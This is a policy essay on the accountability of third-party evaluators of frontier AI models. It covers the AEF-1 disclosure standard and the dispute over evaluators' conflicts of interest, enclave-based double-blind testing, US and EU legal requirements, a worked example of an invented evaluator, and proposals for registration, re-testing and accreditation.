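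Anyone adding these verdicts to METR's track record would need to know the terms of each evaluation. The September summary, for example, relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. If Mythos 5.1 turned out to be much more capable than METR thought, Anthropic's information might be to blame.

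The UK's AI Security Institute was in a similar position after finding a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A jailbreak that worked on the released model would therefore be weak evidence about the institute's skill.

The most widely used standard for such disclosures is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of 12 organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page and the critic Joe Bak-Coleman. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have all adopted the standard. It combines minimum conditions with a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work:

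- **Access.** Evaluators should have enough access and resources for the job. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, tries to meet this condition by testing versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and reasoning settings.
- **Independence.** The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings and whether its staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

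### The dispute over conflicts of interest

The researcher Bak-Coleman thinks these rules are much too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how money and staff move between AI companies, charities funded by people who invested in those companies, and the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement, a test that METR's policy also uses.

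People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. That prompted a second post five days later, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), about gaps in the standard. The checklist question on employment covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is waiting for an offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

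Bak-Coleman reports that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". The checklist for METR's May report on four developers also didn't show that a contributor had recently left OpenAI, one of the four. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but not the developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to protect its future access.

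The criticism of the employment question is convincing, and the Forum could fix the question by asking about the past few years and any current job talks. But the standard's general clause on conflicts is broad enough to cover job talks, and Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosure page, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required.

The posts show that evaluators have ties to the industry, but they don't show that those ties have changed a verdict. Ties are most likely to affect what an evaluator reports, and they tell readers little about whether it can find flaws. A seeded-flaw test measures that skill, so its results complement information about ties. Strict rules about ties would shrink the pool of evaluators, because many people who can evaluate these models learned how at an AI company.

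### What a good report would contain

Reports used to leave out much of this context. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. On that last topic, 17 of the 20 reports contained no information. Only three gave the evaluators' background, which is where their track record would appear. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, not the quality of the evaluation, and all 20 reports predate AEF-1.

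Canada's industry department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* on behalf of the government network that ran the joint tests. The document recommends five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It says the public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, methods of attack and some test questions.

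The advice on uncertainty would prevent unfair comparisons between evaluators. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. Another evaluator that reported a score of 87 per cent on similar questions may have done nothing differently. But the Canadian advice and *Audit Cards* only cover what goes into a report, so neither helps readers notice a report that was never published.

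### Checking a test without seeing the model

*Double Blind Evals* (2026), by Andrew Trask and colleagues, describes the first live trial of secure computing that hides a company's own model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the company. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit institute that Miles Brundage leads. It used unpublished questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium.

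The test ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even its operator can't read it. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run there. The hardware then produced a signed statement of what code it had loaded, and the encrypted model and questions went in only after that. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the trial's limits. Some of Google's code was too complex to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the hardware's statement, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The encryption should slow the computation by less than 5 per cent, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review.

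AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a score. So although the trial showed that the method works, it added nothing to AVERI's public record. The method could still help with re-testing, because several evaluators could examine the same locked copy of a model with their own private questions.

Testing how a model works inside would take more. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a way to provide this access, using controls on what leaves the enclave and a standard interface for reading the model's internal signals. The secure hardware is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

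### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to use outside evaluators, name them or publish their reports. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

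New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), published the day the governor was due to sign the act, described California's rules as effectively becoming law in New York too.

The EU's code of practice goes further by normally requiring developers that sign it to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. A developer must give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and justify its choice of evaluator. If it used none, it must explain why. The AI Office can learn a good deal about evaluators this way, but the public gets at most a summary. Publishing a model's technical documentation is also optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

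Illinois will be the first of these jurisdictions to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance. MINT Research reports that the requirement starts in January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which must publish a summary of each audit. California is also interested, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

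Under an executive order of June 2026, a few US security agencies are developing classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. An archive of evaluators' reports would also need a second reader to catch mistakes.

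None of these rules gives the public a list of the evaluations that took place or a score for any evaluator.

### An invented evaluator's year

Suppose an evaluator called Fenwick carries out 12 confidential evaluations in a year, three for each of four developers. Five of the 12 systems have a serious flaw. Fenwick reports one of these flaws to Developer A and two to Developer D. It misses one at Developer C, which gave it only a week. It finds one at Developer B but leaves it out of the report, hoping that B will hire it again. It also raises a false alarm at A.

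Fenwick has therefore written four critical reports and eight favourable ones. The developers publish six of the twelve. Only one of those six is critical, and it describes the real flaw at A.

An organiser picks three of the 12 evaluations at random for a blind re-test: the one at B with the omitted flaw, one of the critical ones at D, and one of a sound system. The second team finds both flaws and passes the sound system. Fenwick also takes a test with 20 seeded flaws and finds 16. The table shows what each rule would add on its own to the six published reports.

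| Rule | The public | A regulator | A prospective client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | There were 12 evaluations, four of them critical | The same, and which developers to question | The same, and which past clients to call |
| Disclosure of conditions | Access and redactions in all 12, including C's single week | The same | The same, and how much access to offer |
| Third-party scores | 16 of 20 seeded flaws found; one flaw missed in three re-tests | The same | The same, for comparison with other evaluators |
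| Full results to a regulator | Nothing | All 12 reports, and transcripts that contain the omitted flaw | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes a rating |
| Release after two years | Nothing yet; later, all 12 reports | The same | The same |
| Sealed verdicts | 12 fingerprints; later, 12 verdicts with stated confidence | The same | The same, or an early look if a developer agrees |

Suppose that good evaluators find 90 per cent of flaws and poor ones 60 per cent, as in the earlier calculation, and that the odds that Fenwick is good start out even. A client that saw only the seeded-flaw score, with 16 flaws found and four missed, would put the odds at about 2.6 to 1 that Fenwick is good. Someone who knew the truth about all five flawed systems would see that Fenwick reported three flaws and did not report two, and would put the odds at nearly 5 to 1 that it is poor. A regulator with the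 full reports and the re-test results would know of three flaws that Fenwick reported and one that it did not, which leaves the odds close to even.

Fenwick passed two flawed systems, and three random re-tests had only a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so exposing the one miss took some luck. The other miss, at C, will stay hidden until the flaw causes trouble or someone tests the system again.

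The omission at B is Fenwick's worst failure, but under most of the rules it would look the same as an honest miss. The re-test shows only that Fenwick didn't report the flaw. The delayed report and the sealed verdict would also leave the flaw out. A regulator could find it in the transcripts, but would probably search the right ones only if the re-test had shown where to look. The archive and the re-tests are therefore much more useful together than separately.

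### How developers could get round the rules

A developer could avoid bad news by not commissioning an evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as something its members use "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with them. A register of evaluations would have no entry for an untested model, so it would work better if it listed every major model release, with "none" beside any that no outsider had tested. That wouldn't force anyone to hire an evaluator, but it would make missing evaluations easy to see.

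Narrowing an evaluation's scope is harder to detect. Developer C could invite Fenwick to examine one harmless part of its training and then announce that an outside evaluator had found no problems. Disclosure of conditions helps if the evaluator is allowed to state what it asked for and what the developer refused, as Apollo Research and Transluce are at OpenAI. Registering the question before work begins would also reveal if the scope was narrowed partway through.

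A developer could also avoid registration by calling the work consultancy. It might hire three evaluators as advisers, hear their views in private, and commission a formal evaluation from the most lenient, much as bond issuers shop for ratings. To prevent this, any outside organisation that tests an unreleased model or its safeguards should have to register on the day it gets access, whatever the contract calls the work. Some real advisers would have to register too, but the burden would be small because the public entry is short.

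Finally, Developer D could replace Fenwick after its two critical reports. The register would show the change but not the reason. US public companies that change their financial auditor must announce it within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The departing auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with that account. AI developers could follow the same procedure. It wouldn't protect Fenwick's income, though, and Fenwick left out the flaw at B because it feared losing income.

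Several proposals would stop developers from choosing their evaluators or paying them directly. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would assign evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that developers pay into a common fund. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". A common fund alone would be the weakest of these, because a developer that chose its own evaluators could still drop one that criticized it.

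### Who could impose a penalty

Existing penalties apply to developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and New York's can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations of the RAISE Act. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These authorities could punish a developer that lied about an outside evaluation, but they have no comparable power over an evaluator that did poor work.

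Nobody can discipline AI evaluators by revoking their licences, because they don't need licences to work. The AI Evaluator Forum could expel a member that broke AEF-1, but its members would be judging colleagues. Developers can stop hiring an evaluator, but they could do this to a candid evaluator as easily as to an incompetent one. Tlaie and Farrell want national authorities to accredit evaluators. An accreditation body or clearinghouse would be best placed to act, because it could refuse work to an evaluator without waiting for a court.

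Such a body shouldn't punish an evaluator for a single wrong verdict. Evaluators who fear punishment could protect themselves by reporting a problem with everything, much as credit rating agencies seem to have turned pessimistic after 2010. Repeated poor scores on one kind of work would justify withdrawing accreditation for it. Heavier penalties should be for conduct an evaluator can control: failing to register, misstating its access, refusing a re-test or leaving out a serious finding.

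Until such a body exists, evaluators and their funders could adopt the rules that need little enforcement. Funders could make registration a condition of every grant, and a trustee can open a sealed verdict even if the evaluator no longer wants it opened.
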